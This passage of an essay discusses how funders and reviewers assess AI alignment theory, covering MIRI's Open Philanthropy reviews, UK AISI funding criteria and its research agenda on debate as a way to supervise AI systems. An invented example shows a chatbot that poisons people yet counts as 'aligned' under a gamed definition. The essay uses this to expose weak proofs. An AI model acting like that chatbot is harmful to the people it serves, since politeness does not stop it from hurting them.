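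The reviewer had less success asking why MIRI hadn't simply used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with good records. Soares pointed to an example already in the paper, where outcomes come in long runs and a single coin toss decides each run. After a run of ones, the standard method gives heavy weight to the forecaster that always predicts one, although the next run is just as likely to be zeros.

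A reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" asked for a natural example in which its algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier ones don't. Soares agreed that the paper should have had one and supplied it. The example was Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, which has infinitely many axioms. Some earlier methods treat these axioms as independent. If each has a probability of one half, the probability that twenty of them are all true is about one in a million, and the probability that all of them are true is zero, so a reasoner that starts with these probabilities can never come to accept Peano arithmetic.

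### The decision and its reversal

Open Philanthropy called the work, except for the reflection paper, "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers compared the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant so far. Open Philanthropy explained that its assessment might be wrong, that few people were qualified to make one, and that MIRI had helped draw attention to the alignment problem early on. It also reported that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, was generally the most optimistic.

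MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, their lack of enthusiasm was weak evidence about its progress, but Open Philanthropy had no obvious alternative test. Soares agreed that neither of the two probability papers was compelling alone. He was interested in the conflict between the simplest method for respecting logical relations and the simplest method for learning patterns. He had counted the two papers as a single result, but reviewers assessed them separately.

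That conflict led to logical induction, which MIRI had shown to Open Philanthropy in person but had not yet written up. The following year, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but it had by then made other grants in the field and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement.

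The reviewers did well at finding gaps in proofs and spotting claims that went beyond the theorems. Their judgements of importance were much less stable, and one more review helped change the size of the grant.

### What funders look for now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, set up the Alignment Project in 2025 with a group of companies, philanthropies and other public bodies. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria:

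- The proposal is relevant to the project's research priorities, with a well-defined problem.
- It is feasible within its time and budget.
- It is innovative and goes beyond incremental improvements.
- It is actionable, with tangible outputs and a path to use.
- The team is likely to deliver.

None of these criteria tests whether a theorem supports the prose around it. The invented proposal could score well on innovation because "value space" sounds new, and its 500-word problem statement might never mention the triangle inequality. The next stage is a better safeguard, because shortlisted applicants spend four weeks developing the full proposal with a research sponsor, who can ask what φ is. A panel independent of the sponsors then makes the final assessment. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round attracted more than 800 applications.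 Of these, 101 reached the sponsor stage and 60 won funding, so about seven in eight never reached a stage where a sponsor could ask such questions.

AISI's research agendas are more specific about theory. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* concentrates on *debate*, in which AI systems argue so that a weaker judge can supervise them. It asks researchers to improve a particular bound or show that it can't be improved, and to prove a conjecture or find a counterexample. It also asks whether a central definition is the right one, and how well the problems with provable guarantees match real deployment. In work it wants people to extend, the agenda identifies a weak assumption. The theorems for one form of debate assume everyone knows which steps of an argument are unreliable, which the agenda calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

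UK AISI's *Learning Theory* similarly asks researchers to examine the assumptions behind models of training. It also asks for guarantees for agents that can run on today's largest computers, so that alignment proofs apply to real systems and not only idealised ones. These requests leave less room for mathiness than the general criteria, because a reviewer can tell whether someone has improved a bound.

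In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) announced AISI's fund to users of the Lean proof assistant and wrote that a core aim was to bring more experts in complexity theory and other areas of theory into safety work, including people new to it. These newcomers should be good at finding errors in proofs, but may be less able to judge whether an assumption about AI systems is reasonable. As of late 2026, applications are closed. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* mentions further academic grants but no similar programme this year.

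### False alarms and false passes

A reviewer who applies these checks too strictly will reject good work. Unfolding the proof is the riskiest check, because the off-switch theorem also reduces to one line about averages. In an email that Soares included with the reply, Yudkowsky expected useful safety techniques to have very simple cores that most reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. He saw hard-looking proofs in MIRI's own work as a sign that researchers were still confused. A short proof is therefore a reason to look at what the assumptions exclude, but it is not enough by itself to reject a paper.

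The search for older names can also mislead, since applying a known theorem to a new subject can be valuable, as compressed sensing was for superposition. Some sound theorems have no small example. Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem applies only to an infinite list of programs, because a table of correct answers solves the problem for any finite list.

A trivial object will often satisfy an early definition. That matters less if the author says the definition is provisional and what would make them drop it, as honest exploratory writers do. Lipton and Steinhardt would set aside their own advice if following it would prevent an idea from being shared. They also warn that overworked reviewers fall into a "check-list" mentality and reward formulaic papers over more ambitious ones. Reviewers could misuse these checks in the same way.

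A determined author can pass most of the checks. Suppose the invented author learns about the trivial map and excludes it by requiring φ to reach every point in value space. We can still take any map that meets this condition and shift all its points by the same amount until the poisoner's point lands on v*. The shift leaves the distances between points unchanged, and the map still reaches every point, so all the conditions hold and the poisoner counts as perfectly aligned.

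The author might instead define φ as the share of a chatbot's replies that contain no insults, with v* equal to 1. The definition now excludes a rude chatbot, nobody can shift the points, and a small example is easy to build. But a chatbot that poisons people still counts as aligned if it is polite. Restating the theorem literally exposes this, because the theorem is about insults while the abstract is about human values. An author could get past that check too by writing a careful abstract and making the larger claim in a talk or press interview. A proof assistant's certificate would not catch any of this, because it covers only the proof.

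### What can a reviewer do without the mathematics?

A reviewer who can't follow the proof can still ask the author to restate the theorem without its special names, give a case it excludes, and say which assumption is most likely to be false of a real AI system. An author who understands the result should be able to answer in a few paragraphs. Language models can help look for a trivial object. The reviewer should then work through the suggestion or send it to the author, since checking a counterexample is usually easier than finding one.

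Before sending MIRI's papers out, Open Philanthropy's Nick Beckstead asked Soares to forecast the reviews and say which results would be informative. Any funder can do the same with little effort. It gives the author a chance to explain in advance why a bad review might be misleading, and makes it harder to invent such a reason afterwards.

For larger sums, a specialist is worth paying for. The reflection paper was motivated by self-updating software, and its outside reviewer raised a point that non-experts might easily miss. The software would need a program, running inside the logic, to check the proofs that come with each update, and Fallenstein and Kumar seemed not to have built one. Soares agreed with the reviewer's overview and described a follow-on project that was making slow progress.

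The funder should ask the specialist specific questions, such as what the theorem excludes and whether the abstract describes it correctly. Open Philanthropy asked how hard it would be for someone else to derive the results, but an author can make results harder to derive without making the claims more accurate. It is also safer to hire two specialists, since only one of the two outside reviewers of the delays paper identified the faulty steps. The funder should send the specialists' objections to the author before deciding. In 2016 Soares could answer one objection by pointing to an example already in the paper.
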